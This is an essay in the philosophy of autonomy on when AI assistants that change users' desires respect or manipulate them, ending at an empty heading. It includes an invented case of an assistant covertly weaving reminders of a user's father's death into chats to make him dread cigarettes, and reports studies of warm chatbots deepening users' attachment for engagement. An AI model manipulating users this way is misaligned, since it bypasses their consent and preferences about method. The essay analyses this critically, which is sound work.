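# When AI assistants help people change their own desires: which changes respect autonomy

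## What it means to change a desire, and six cases to judge

An AI assistant is a conversational computer system that a person consults or instructs, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The term also includes chatbots that people use as coaches or companions. People often use these systems for work, but sometimes for personal matters. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports on a random sample of one million conversations with Claude, the company's assistant. In roughly 6% of them, people wanted a view on what they should do in their own lives, most often about health, work, relationships or money.

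A person may ask an AI assistant for help losing a craving, caring more about the distant future, or no longer minding that something is out of reach. Others find that what they want has shifted after weeks of talking to an assistant, though they never asked for that. A change in what a person wants or values is a preference change. The moral question is when such a change respects the person's autonomy, meaning roughly that they govern themselves, and when it amounts to manipulation. It is hard to say how often assistants change what people want. Anthropic notes that one cannot tell from transcripts alone whether Claude changed anyone's mind.

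### Desires, beliefs, habits and options

A desire usually shows itself in several ways at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She tends to make herself a cup, feels an urge for it until she does, finds the thought of it pleasant, and keeps coming back to that thought. On the most widely held theory, only the tendency to act is essential, so to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Rival theories define desire by pleasure, by the object's seeming good, by the way it draws attention, or by a kind of learning from reward. Whether someone has got rid of a desire can depend on which theory is right. If a smoker has lost all disposition to light up but still delights in the idea of a cigarette, the desire is gone on the action theory but not on the pleasure theory.

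A belief is supposed to fit the world, and it is mistaken if it does not. A desire is for the world to be a certain way, and a person whose desire goes unmet has not made a mistake. A preference compares two things a person might want, as when someone would rather hike than see a film.

These things are easy to confuse, even in an ordinary request. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), a study of how people perceive chatbots that display their reasoning, one sample user tells the chatbot that they would like to drink more water and less soda. Suppose the user is a woman who drinks several cans of soda a day. She could come to drink less of it for four different reasons.

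She might learn that soda is worse for her teeth than she thought, and give it up while liking it as much as ever. Strohmaier and Messerli describe a purer case in *Preference Change*. Someone offered one of two lottery tickets does not care which she gets until she learns that the left-hand ticket has won, and then she strongly prefers it. Her new preference comes from this news and her existing desire for a winning ticket, so her fundamental preferences have not changed.

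Decision theory makes the difference precise. In Leonard Savage's version, a person values an act by multiplying the probability of each possible state of the world by the utility of what the act would lead to in that state, then adding up the results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the taste of soda has a utility of 10 for this woman, damage to her teeth has a utility of −30, and a glass of water has a utility of 0. If she puts the chance of damage at 10%, the soda comes to 10 − (0.1 × 30) = 7, and she drinks it. If a dentist persuades her that the chance is 40%, the soda comes to 10 − 12 = −2, and she takes the water. If instead her estimate stays at 10% but her taste for soda fades from 10 to 2, the soda comes to 2 − 3 = −1, and she again takes the water. Her behavior changes in the same way both times, but what she fundamentally wants changes only when her taste fades, because that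 changes a utility, whereas the dentist changed only a probability.

Habit involves no such calculation. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, defines habits as well-practised behaviours that cues set off automatically, without the person having the goal in mind. If the woman opens a can whenever she sits down at her desk, she may hardly want it. Dill and Holton (2014), in *The Addict in Us all*, offer a practical way to tell habit from craving. Monitoring a habit, such as nail-biting, does much to help a person override it. A smoker who notices that he has reached for a cigarette without thinking has dealt with the habit, but he still has the craving.

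Or she might change her options, by keeping no soda in the house. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, uses the example of someone who wants five minutes on social media, knows that once logged on he will want thirty, and installs an app that cuts him off at five. The app doesn't change his desire for the other twenty-five minutes; it only stops him from having them. Desires do sometimes follow options, as in the philosopher Jon Elster's classic study of people who stop wanting what they cannot get, but the change in desire is then a separate event with its own explanation.

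Last, the desire itself might go away. The chatbot in *Watching AI Think* suggests slowly replacing soda with flavoured or sparkling water, to help the user adjust their taste. If that works, the woman can stand in front of a full fridge, with the same beliefs as before, and not want a soda.

This last kind of change often needs something other than argument. Dill and Holton separate desires that depend on reasons from desires that do not. Someone who wants a new gadget and then reads one dismissive review after another stops wanting it, without having to resist the desire. Cravings work differently on the theory Dill and Holton adopt. The brain's dopamine system builds long-term wants for things that have brought reward, and cues then trigger those wants whatever the person believes. Their best evidence comes from rats, which will work hard for something that gives them no pleasure if a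 drug has raised their dopamine. Applying this to humans is an inference, though it fits the familiar experience of reaching for more crisps while expecting to feel sick. If they are right, an assistant that only supplies facts about sugar may leave a craving for soda unchanged. To change it, the assistant has to get the woman to practise something, or work on her in some other way, which raises questions about method.

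Some economists deny that fundamental wants ever change. Pettigrew illustrates their view with a person who prefers rollercoasters at twenty and steam trains at ninety. They can say this person always wanted whatever gives the most physical pleasure, and only the body changed. They could likewise treat the soda drinker's new taste as information about what now pleases her. This explanation works less well for larger changes. Pettigrew objects that it is hard to name a constant want that makes someone prefer a childless life before adopting a child and parenthood afterwards.

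### Desires about desires

A first-order desire is a desire for something that is not itself a desire, such as a soda, a cigarette or a promotion. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. The woman who wishes she did not want soda has one, and so does the man who wishes he enjoyed his work more and wanted it more. In the 1970s, Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin built an influential account of autonomy on the capacity to have second-order desires.

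Second-order desires can be mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who wants to yell at a drunken reveller under the window and also wants not to act on that desire. This person probably just wants to avoid having rocks thrown at the window. Likewise, the soda drinker may object to her taste for soda only because of her dental bills, and would keep it if the bills stopped. Or she may dislike being controlled by a craving, in which case lower bills would not satisfy her. An assistant cannot tell which reason she has from "help me want this less" alone.

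Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that people also have preferences about how their preferences form. The soda drinker might welcome a weaker taste for sugar and still object to getting it through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues therefore treat the result and the method as things a person can accept or refuse separately.

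### Autonomy, freedom and welfare

Being autonomous means governing oneself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* distinguishes personal autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself and pursue a course in life, from moral autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to give oneself the moral law. Personal autonomy is the kind that matters when an assistant helps someone change a desire, and it doesn't depend on whether the desire is virtuous.

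According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most accounts of autonomy require competence and authenticity. A competent person can reason, control herself, and avoid systematic self-deception. She is authentic if the desires that move her are in some sense her own. Changing a desire mainly raises questions about authenticity, since a competent adult can act on a desire that someone else planted. The encyclopedia also separates basic autonomy, a minimal status that most adults have, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. If we judged AI assistants by the ideal, nearly every change of desire would fail, as would nearly every change prompted by friends. A person can also be autonomous in some parts of life and not in others. An addicted smoker may run the rest of his life as he sees fit but lack that control over cigarettes.

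Freedom concerns whether a person can act as she wants, while autonomy concerns whether the wants are her own. If a drinks company secretly induces a craving for soda in someone who lives next door to a shop, she is free to satisfy it. A prisoner may have desires that are fully his own and be able to act on almost none of them. But, as Pettigrew points out, many theorists hold that taking away a person's options also reduces their autonomy, particularly if they would have chosen those options. This is a problem for people who restrict their own future choices.

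Autonomy is also different from welfare, or well-being, which is what is ultimately good for a person rather than useful for getting something else. A doctor who secretly altered the soda drinker's palate might greatly improve her dental health, but would bypass her judgement. A woman can also come to love free climbing after long, independent reflection and be worse off for it.

Whether welfare can settle the hard cases depends on what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the usual theories into hedonist, desire and objective-list views. On desire views, a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants. An assistant that changes what she wants therefore also changes the standard for measuring how well her life goes, and almost any change can pass if the new desires are easy to satisfy. The other two views keep a fixed standard, which is pleasure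 for hedonists and a list of goods such as health and knowledge for objective-list theorists. But some of these lists include autonomy, and theorists who use them need to know whether a change respected autonomy before they can say whether it did the person good.

### How an assistant comes to change what someone wants

Sometimes the user asks for the change, as when the soda drinker tells the assistant about a desire she would rather not have and the assistant proposes something to do about it. Her request doesn't settle by itself whether the change respects her autonomy. She may have asked for an outcome without choosing a method, asked on a bad day, or asked because she was mistaken about what she can have.

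Assistants sometimes change people's desires as a side effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) found that even a brief talk with an assistant told to stay neutral shifted people's value priorities for a time. Longer exposure can do more. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), about 2,000 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Kirk and colleagues had tuned the chatbot to different degrees of warmth, from cold and formal to eager for a relationship. At the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, and that sadness grew over the month, mainly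 in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. The warm versions also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. People had come to want the warm chatbots more even though they liked them less, and the study found no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health. A third of the participants had already turned to AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the previous year, most of them to general-purpose assistants.

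Sometimes the provider, the company that runs the system, seeks the change. Franklin and colleagues wrote mainly about recommender systems, which choose what a person sees next on a platform. Companies build these systems to get clicks, purchases and time on the site, and shaping behaviour this way can end up shaping taste too. The worry extends to assistants. In a June 2025 study of emotional conversations with Claude, its developer, Anthropic, said it wanted to avoid AIs exploiting users' emotions for engagement or revenue, whether because of their training or their makers' business incentives.

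A single conversation can follow more than one of these routes. *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (Axios, 2025) highlights a finding from the same study that longer counselling or coaching conversations occasionally turn into companionship, even though the user did not come for that. Users also can't easily tell whether such an effect was designed. Kirk and colleagues suggest that training models on short-term approval may produce systems that play on people's need for connection, and this could happen without anyone at the company intending it.

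### Six cases

These cases are invented. In the first four, the user asks for something, and in the last two, the change happens without the user asking for it. The dieter asks for a limit on his options rather than a new desire, but what he wants changes between giving the instruction and placing the order.

1. The smoker. A man who has smoked for years asks an assistant to help him stop wanting cigarettes. Cutting down would not satisfy him, because he wants the craving itself to go.

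2. The employee. A man has long wanted a promotion and now thinks he will never get it. He asks an assistant to help him stop wanting it, so that he can be content in the job he has.

3. The saver. A woman puts aside less for old age than she thinks she should, and her future self leaves her cold. She asks an assistant to make her care more about her future. It agrees but will not describe the methods it is going to use, and she tells it to go ahead.

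4. The dieter. A man on a diet tells his assistant to refuse if he ever asks it to order fast food. Some days later he asks for a burger and says that he has changed his mind.

5. The companion. A lonely woman starts talking to a companion chatbot in the evenings. Months later she prefers its company to that of her friends. She never asked for this to happen, and she says she is glad that it did.

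6. The dilemma. A man has the offer of a better-paid job in another city, and his partner wants to stay where they are. He talks it through with a neutral assistant, which raises points on both sides and recommends nothing. By the end his career weighs more with him, against his partner's wishes, than it did when he sat down.

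## The view that endorsement makes a change your own

On the endorsement view, a desire, or a change in a desire, belongs to a person if that person approves of it on reflection. This explains why most people would think it matters that the smoker asked for his craving to be removed. If a neighbour had removed it by slipping a drug into his coffee, his lungs would be just as well off, but the neighbour would have done something to him. When he asks for the change, he is doing something himself, with help.

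The endorsement view has several strengths. Parents, friends and advertisers influence everyone's desires, so nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required desires without outside causes. People can, however, reflect on their desires and approve of them. The endorsement test doesn't require any particular desires, so a monk and a gambler can both pass it, and people can accept help and still pass. It also fits common views about interference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin with the idea that a decision deserves protection if it comes from the person's own values, but not if it conflicts with them. For example, hiding a man's cigarettes can be kind if he hates smoking, but an imposition if he loves it. In *Reasons and Passions*, Scanlon recalls that Frankfurt's first article on the subject seemed both new and obviously true.

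### Frankfurt's three addicts

That article, "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person", appeared in 1971 and is reprinted in *Free Will* (Watson 1982). Frankfurt wanted to know what distinguishes persons from other creatures. Animals have desires too, and some seem to deliberate, but they seem to lack any wish to be different from how they are. In later lectures, Frankfurt (2005) described the human ability as a kind of detachment, in which people can watch what goes on in their own minds and want to stay as they are or to change.

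Frankfurt defines a person's will as the first-order desire that actually moves him to act, or would move him if he acted. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular desire be one's will. Frankfurt gives the example of a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. The doctor has a second-order desire without a second-order volition, because he wants to want the drug but has no wish to take it. He might sensibly arrange things so that he can't.

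Frankfurt then compares three addicts who all take the drug. The unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to refrain. He sides with the desire to refrain but always takes the drug anyway. Siding with that desire makes it "more truly his own", and he can sensibly say that the force driving him to the drug is not his. The wanton addict may have the same two desires, and may be clever about finding a supplier, but he does not care which desire he acts on. The willing addict is delighted with his condition, according to Pomona College's course notes on the article. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, adds that if his craving faded, he would do whatever it took to get it back.

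Frankfurt argues that the willing addict's will is not free, because he would crave the drug whatever he thought about craving it, but that he still takes it of his own free will, because this is the will he wants. Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, distinguishes control from self-expression and argues that both addicts lack control over what they do, but only the willing addict's action expresses who he is. The lonely woman with the companion chatbot may be in the willing addict's position. She might be unable to give up the evening conversations if she tried, and still endorse her attachment to them.

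### Dworkin and the capacity to change

Frankfurt was writing about free will, but later writers borrowed his account as a model of autonomy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. Dworkin (1981) wrote about autonomy directly. In *The Concept of Autonomy*, he held that a person is autonomous only if he identifies with the influences that motivate him, taking them as his own, and came to do so in an acceptable way.

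By 1988, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, Gerald Dworkin had dropped the demand for identification. He now defined autonomy as the capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of one's higher-order preferences and values. He made the change partly in response to an objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that requiring approval is too demanding because people have many traits that are plainly theirs but that they don't approve of. A man with a short temper may wish he were calmer, but he is still responsible for his outbursts and still runs his own life.

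Approval can also be too easy to get. An unwilling addict could come to identify with his craving by ceasing to mind it. On this view, giving up would make him autonomous, even though his craving was as strong as ever. Dworkin's later account avoids this result because it holds that autonomy requires "some ability both to alter one's preferences and to make them effective" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*).

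The two versions can lead to different conclusions about the same conversation. The man with the job offer has never asked himself whether he approves of caring more about his career. If autonomy requires actual endorsement, his new priority is not yet autonomous. On Dworkin's later account, he may still be autonomous, provided he can raise the question and act on his answer.

### The goal, the method, the process and the result

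"Endorsement" is vague unless we say what the person is endorsing. The smoker can approve of the goal, which is to stop craving cigarettes, or of the method the assistant plans to use. He can approve of the process while it runs, for instance by deciding in the second week to carry on. He can also approve of the result, but by then he is judging with altered desires, and his verdict may conflict with the one he gave beforehand.

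Frankfurt's second-order desires are desires about which desires to have, so they cover the goal and the result of a change. Franklin and colleagues cite him on this point and extend the idea to the method. They call a preference about how one's preferences form a "preference-change preference", and they treat it as separate because an acceptable end does not always justify the means.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, distinguish wishing you didn't have a preference from wanting to change it. A person who enjoys a film and wishes he didn't has what they call a guilty pleasure, but he doesn't necessarily want to lose the taste for it. By contrast, one of the two authors dislikes mushrooms and would like to start liking them, so as not to miss out on the dishes. A user who tells an assistant "I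 wish I didn't love these shows" is probably describing a guilty pleasure, and it would be presumptuous for the assistant to start trying to change the user's taste.

### The smoker's case, step by step

The smoker wants to smoke, and he also wants to refrain. He has a second-order volition that the desire to refrain should win. He has also asked for the craving itself to disappear, and that wish is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's wider sense. If he only resisted the craving every day, he would have the will he wants, but he would still have the craving.

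Suppose a man wants to stop craving cigarettes, and an assistant proposes three exercises: writing down when each craving comes, waiting ten minutes before lighting up, and picturing his morning cigarette together with the cough that follows it. The assistant explains that the last exercise is meant to make the thought of smoking less pleasant, and he agrees to all three. In the second week he is irritable and misses the breaks with his colleagues. The assistant asks if he wants to go on, and he does. Three months later he walks past a group of smokers, feels no pull, and is glad. He has endorsed the goal, the method, the process and the result. If endorsement makes a change someone's own, this change is fully his, even though the assistant played a large part in it.

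In another version of the case, the man has the same goal but the assistant uses a different method. It has learned from earlier conversations that his father died of lung disease, and over several weeks it works small reminders of the death into chats about recipes and football, instead of proposing exercises. Eventually he stops craving cigarettes, because the sight of one fills him with dread. When he finds out what the assistant did, he is furious, though he doesn't want to start smoking again.

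The change passes a test based only on the goal and the result, because he wanted to lose the craving and is glad to have lost it. It fails if the test also includes his preferences about method, because he would have refused this method. Both judgements seem right, and they are compatible. He endorses the desires he now has, but he has a complaint about what the assistant did to produce them, and he can make that complaint without wanting the craving back.

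Some people do say "whatever it takes", but asking for a goal, however badly one wants it, does not by itself mean agreeing to every method of reaching it. Someone can want to be thin without agreeing to have their jaw wired shut. The saver's permission is harder to interpret, because she told the assistant to go ahead without knowing what it would do. Frankfurt mentions in a footnote a man who admires someone so much that he wants to be moved by whatever moves that person, without knowing what that is. Such a wish is possible, but it hardly shows that the man approves of the particular desire he would end up with. Similarly, the saver has endorsed trusting the assistant, but her endorsement probably doesn't cover methods she has never heard of.

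Franklin and colleagues say that a weak preference about one's preferences should not automatically override a strong first-order one. For example, someone who loves smoking but occasionally feels a faint regret about it has a second-order desire to stop wanting cigarettes. An assistant that treated this regret as an instruction would be putting the person's weaker preference ahead of their stronger one.

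### Recommender systems and what people wish they wanted

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, applies Frankfurt's account to recommender systems. Brown takes from Frankfurt the idea of volitional alignment, which means acting on desires that one reflectively endorses, and argues that current recommenders work against it by design because they learn from behaviour. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring rule that does not measure whether users want to have the desires they act on. It gives 1 point for a predicted "like", 3 for a predicted comment and 10 for a predicted share, plus points for the time a user will probably spend looking.

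Brown borrows an argument from the economist Amartya Sen. An observer who sees a man light a cigarette cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Likewise, a user who stops at a video for twelve seconds may like such videos, or may think them a waste of time and have stopped because this one was flashy. He may also have hated it, or looked away because his spouse was talking to him. A system that learns only from the twelve seconds will send more such videos to willing and unwilling addicts alike.

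Brown cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song as evidence that people often watch more than they would choose to. The experiment let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence of a problem with self-control but weaker evidence about second-order desires, since a person can want to spend less time on a phone without caring how strongly he is drawn to it.

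Ashton and Franklin use the same ideas against some technical remedies for manipulation. Several research groups have proposed recommenders that avoid shifting users' preferences, or that are penalized for shifts that would not have happened naturally. Ashton and Franklin object that some users welcome a shift, and that tracing its cause doesn't show whether it is welcome. They would have the system ask users beforehand, much as film ratings warn viewers. The system would then have to predict how a recommendation will change someone, which is a lot to assume.

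A conversational assistant has an advantage over a video feed because it can ask people what they would like to want. Brown favours recommenders that users can instruct in this way, but thinks a system that served only the desires people had already endorsed would cut them off from some of the experiences through which they find out what they endorse. For example, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. She would probably never have requested either.

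### Where the approval stops

If the smoker's craving is not fully his because he disapproves of it, what makes his disapproval his? A third-order desire might endorse it, but then that desire needs endorsing too, and so on without end. Frankfurt saw the problem in 1971 and answered that a person can end the series by identifying "decisively" with one of his first-order desires. Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, called this arbitrary, because refusing to go any higher does not show that the level where one stopped is special.

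Frankfurt later accepted part of the criticism. Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* reports that Frankfurt admitted his notion of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure". His improved answer compares making such a commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures can keep rechecking the total, but once he is sure of it he has a good reason to stop, because he expects every further check to agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this account, a commitment is decisive if the person makes it without reservation and sees no reason to deliberate further.

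This deals with the infinite series, because the smoker doesn't need a fourth-order opinion if he is confident that further thought wouldn't change his mind. But people who want to give something up are often ambivalent about it. The encyclopedia also reports Edwina Barvosa-Carter's argument that ambivalence is inescapable in much decision-making, especially for people who have inherited conflicting values. Many smokers can't give wholehearted endorsement, so a usable test has to accept something less, and an assistant that relies on half-hearted endorsement has good reason to ask again later.

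Other philosophers stop the series differently. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) contrasts Frankfurt's approach, based on how a person's desires are structured, with a procedural approach in the tradition of Dworkin, John Christman and Alfred Mele. On a procedural approach, a person's reflection counts if it took place under the right conditions, and the person doesn't need a further layer of desire to endorse it.

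### Why a higher desire should win

Watson's more basic objection was that second-order desires are themselves only desires, so in a conflict they just add to the number of competing desires. A person can even be a wanton about them. Suppose the smoker wants to lose his craving because he would like to look disciplined, but doesn't much care whether this wish prevails. It is hard to see why the wish should count as more his own than the craving just because it is about another desire.

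Watson thought the important distinction is between desiring something and valuing it. He imagines a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. The urge is alien to her because she sees nothing good in acting on it, and explaining this doesn't require a second-order desire. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends he would say make up a good and defensible life, if he were calm and not deceiving himself. People usually ask first which course of action is worth taking, and only then want their desires to match. By this reasoning, the smoker's request carries weight because he judges that a life without cigarettes would be better.

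Frankfurt replied in later work that if he somehow concluded that seeking his children's well-being was not desirable, he suspected he would go on loving them, and he denied that this love would be foreign to him. If that is right, people can wholeheartedly identify with desires that their own judgement does not support. Whittingham's *Towards a Horizontal Theory of Autonomy* describes Laura Ekstrom's account, which tries to keep part of each man's view. She holds that the preferences that represent a person are higher-order desires that he formed in search of the good and that fit with the rest of what he accepts and prefers.

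The example of the children shows that value judgements alone don't explain why some desires have authority. But it doesn't support the idea that a desire gains authority by being second-order, because love for one's children is first-order. The smoker's wish gets its authority from how it connects with his reasons and with the other things he cares about. An assistant will therefore learn more by asking why he wants to lose the craving than by merely recording that he does.

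### Friedman's wife

Marilyn Friedman argued in 1986 that a desire a person rejects can be more her own than one she endorses. Suppose a wife was raised to believe that a woman should obey her husband. She wants to be obedient and approves of wanting it, but she keeps feeling a desire to rebel, which she regards as a fault. On Frankfurt's account, the desire to rebel is not truly hers. To Friedman, it seems more her own than her wish to obey. Watson's account has the same problem, because when thinking calmly she would call obedience part of a good life.

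Suppose she asks an assistant to help her stop resenting her husband's orders. Like the smoker, she has a first-order desire that she disowns and a calm, sincere wish to lose it. An assistant that considered only endorsement would help her.

Friedman proposed that desires of different orders should be integrated, and that none counts as the true self merely because of its level. That seems right, but it leaves open how to treat the smoker, whose craving is also a stubborn first-order desire at odds with his considered view. Dill and Holton's distinction between desires that depend on reasons and desires that don't helps separate the two cases. The wife can probably say what is unfair about the orders, and her resentment would ease if they became fairer, whereas the smoker's craving doesn't depend on any such complaint. A defender of endorsement can then say that the wife hasn't finished reflecting,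 because she has treated her resentment as a fault when it rests on reasons. On this view, an assistant should discuss those reasons with her before helping her get rid of the resentment.

This defence works only because something in her resists. *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a related character, Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves willingly to a new city for his job, and counts her own friendships as insignificant by comparison. The description mentions no rebellious desire that an assistant could ask her to consider. If her deference is not fully her own, the reason must be how she came to it or the circumstances it suits.

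### When one influence produces both the desire and the approval

In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson raises the case of the citizens of *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a state that conditions people from birth to like the lives it gives them. These citizens may well have second-order volitions and act on them successfully, so that they want what they want to want. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a smaller example, in which a hypnotist tampers with someone's second-order desires. If the hypnotist plants a desire and the approval of it in the same session, the approval gives no reason to count the desire as the person's own.

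This objection applies to the companion chatbot, because the same months of conversation that led the lonely woman to prefer it to her friends may also have made her glad of that preference. Her saying she is glad is evidence that the attachment fits her own values only if she would be less likely to say so when it didn't fit. If, to use invented numbers, 90% of users say they are glad of a new attachment whether or not it fits their values, her report is no evidence that hers fits. If the rate is still 90% when the attachment fits but only 30% when it doesn't, her report triples the odds that hers fits.

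Ashton and Franklin propose that recommenders respect people's preferences about their preferences. They concede that a recommender could change those higher-level preferences too, and would then be permitted to change people's other preferences. They do not know how easy this would be, but they think higher-level preferences are more stable than ordinary ones, which would give people some protection.

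Frankfurt accepted the consequence. He held that it does not matter what caused a person's higher-order desires, only whether the person identifies with them. If the smoker wants to quit because of a public health campaign, for example, people would still consider the wish the smoker's own. But Frankfurt's position also implies that the hypnotist's subject is autonomous, which few people accept. Watson admitted that his own account has the same problem, since conditioning can produce values as well as desires.

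Christman's remedy is to ask whether the person would reject the desire after reflecting on how it came about. The woman could learn, for example, that the company had trained the chatbot to keep her talking, and then consider whether she still welcomes the attachment. If she does, her approval is stronger evidence that the attachment is her own. It is still not conclusive, because the influence that shaped the attachment may also have shaped how she reflects on it.

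The smoker has a stronger claim than the woman that the change is his own. He wanted to be rid of his craving before he spoke to the assistant, so the assistant cannot have caused that wish. The woman had no earlier wish to prefer a chatbot to her friends. She endorsed the preference only after the chatbot began to influence her, so how much her endorsement counts depends on how the chatbot brought it about.

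## The view that some desires are suspect because of the circumstances they fit

Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife passes the endorsement test, but many people are still uneasy about her because she prefers the one life open to her. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if it developed partly because the person believed other options were out of reach. The employee who asks an assistant to help him stop wanting a promotion is unusual because he is deliberately seeking such a preference.

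### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes high on a vine, fails to reach them, and says that they are too green anyway. Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1983, uses the fable against utilitarianism, here the view that a society should satisfy people's wants as far as it can. On that view, the fox loses nothing if others keep him from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would never get them. Elster asks why satisfying wants should be the criterion of justice if the wants may come from "a process that preempts the choice". Once the employee has stopped wanting the promotion, a manager at his firm could exploit the utilitarian reasoning to say that withholding it does him no harm.

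Elster opens the chapter with La Fontaine's version of the fable, which La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Adapting sometimes is better, and Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, accepts that it is often a very good idea and that it can help people living under oppression survive.

Some preferences that seem to have adapted to circumstances have not. Enoch imagines a teenager who would rather be a composer than a philosopher, and a philosopher than a lawyer. She finds out that she lacks the talent to compose great music, and takes up philosophy. She always preferred philosophy to law, so that preference has not adapted. Her preferences have adapted only if she now ranks philosophy above composing, and would do so even if she could become a great composer. It would also not be adaptation if she changed her ranking because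 she learned that she would lose most of her friendships as a composer, since she would then be responding to what the career is like.

By this standard, the employee could settle into his present job without adaptive change. He would stop chasing the promotion but still take it if offered. Enoch mentions research on people with permanent colostomies, who report higher well-being than they had expected, and higher than patients with temporary colostomies. They would still prefer to live without one. An assistant should ask the employee whether he mainly wants to be content or to stop wanting the promotion, because it may be able to help him become content without changing that desire.

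Enoch thinks that when a preference does adapt, it is usually irrational in one respect. A good reason to prefer philosophy would be something about philosophy, but the teenager's reason is that wanting to compose makes her unhappy, which is a fact about her desire. Enoch compares this to being paid to believe that the number of stars is even. The money makes the belief worth having, but it isn't evidence. He acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether such reasons are always of the wrong kind. Either way, he denies that they make a preference less the person's own.

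### Adapting unawares and changing on purpose

Elster objected to only some ways of fitting one's desires to one's options. In what he called character planning, a person sees that his options are limited and deliberately shapes his desires to suit them. Elster thought this could be good for autonomy. He noticed that adaptation, by contrast, tends to make people cut back their desires further than they need to. It also tends to work by lowering their opinion of what they can't have, whereas character planning tends to work by raising their opinion of what they can. These are only tendencies, though, and they don't explain why one process should be worse than the other. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, finds three attempts at a sharper distinction in Elster's work and argues that none succeeds as stated.

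Elster sometimes described adaptation as a "purely causal process", in contrast to character planning, in which a person engineers the change himself. But planning is a causal process too. If an assistant sets the employee exercises and they work, the exercises cause his desire to fade.

Elster also wrote that adaptation happens behind the person's back, which suggests that adapted desires are suspect because the change is unconscious. But Colburn points out that people form most of their preferences unconsciously. Hardly anyone has to cultivate a wish for sleep at the end of the day, and nobody thinks the wish threatens their autonomy for that reason.

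Elster's remaining suggestion was that drives shape adaptive preferences, while second-order desires, which he called meta-preferences, shape planned ones. This differs from the contrast between conscious and unconscious change, since someone who is always ravenous may consciously cultivate a taste for cheap food so that they can eat more. The suggestion also has the same problems as Frankfurt's and Dworkin's theories. Friedman's obedient wife may want only obedient desires because her society offers so little to an independent woman. Her second-order desire would then itself be a case of sour grapes, but under this definition any change it caused in her other desires would still count as character planning.

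The employee's request is character planning in all three senses, because he takes deliberate steps, knows what he is doing, and acts on a second-order desire. This would still be true if he had given up hope of promotion because his firm never promoted people like him. Anyone who thinks the assistant should act differently in that case needs another reason. Colburn looks for one in influences that have to stay hidden from the person, and other critics look at the life the desire suits or at whether the constraint is just.

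### Whether the desire suits a good life

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum hold that public policy should aim at capabilities, meaning what people are really able to do and be. One reason is that people who have had little for a long time may come to want little, and a policy that only satisfied their wants would leave them where they are. Nussbaum (2001) argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* that some existing preferences are bad bases for policy. She includes many things on her list of central capabilities even though women have not wanted them for themselves.

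Serene Khader's book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* is about women in poor countries and the organisations that try to help them. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader considers a preference adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, if the person formed it in conditions that do not favour flourishing, and if scrutiny and better conditions might persuade the person to change it. Under this definition, an adaptive preference need not be irrational or unconscious.

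Khader also describes three mistakes that would-be helpers make. They may assume a choice shows what someone wants most when she is only making the best of a bad situation. They may overlook a trade-off that others have imposed on her. For example, a woman who risks HIV rather than anger her husband may care a great deal about her health, but she could lose her income and her physical safety if she refused him. Or they may mistake an unfamiliar way of living well for deprivation. An assistant could easily make any of these mistakes, since it often knows little about a user's life beyond what the user has typed.

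In Khader's view, Nussbaum and Sen treat deprived people as if they generally failed to want what is good for them. She thinks the failure is selective, so a woman may give up her share of food but still resist her husband in other ways, and a helper can build on that resistance. The reviewer doubts that Nussbaum and Sen missed this.

Khader does not think that adaptive preferences show a lack of autonomy. One of her reasons is that helpers who thought so might encourage people to abandon their whole system of values. The reviewer replies that this risk is a reason not to encourage people to do that, but doesn't show that the preferences are autonomous. That seems right, though Khader can still object to the preferences on grounds of welfare.

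### When injustice shapes the desire

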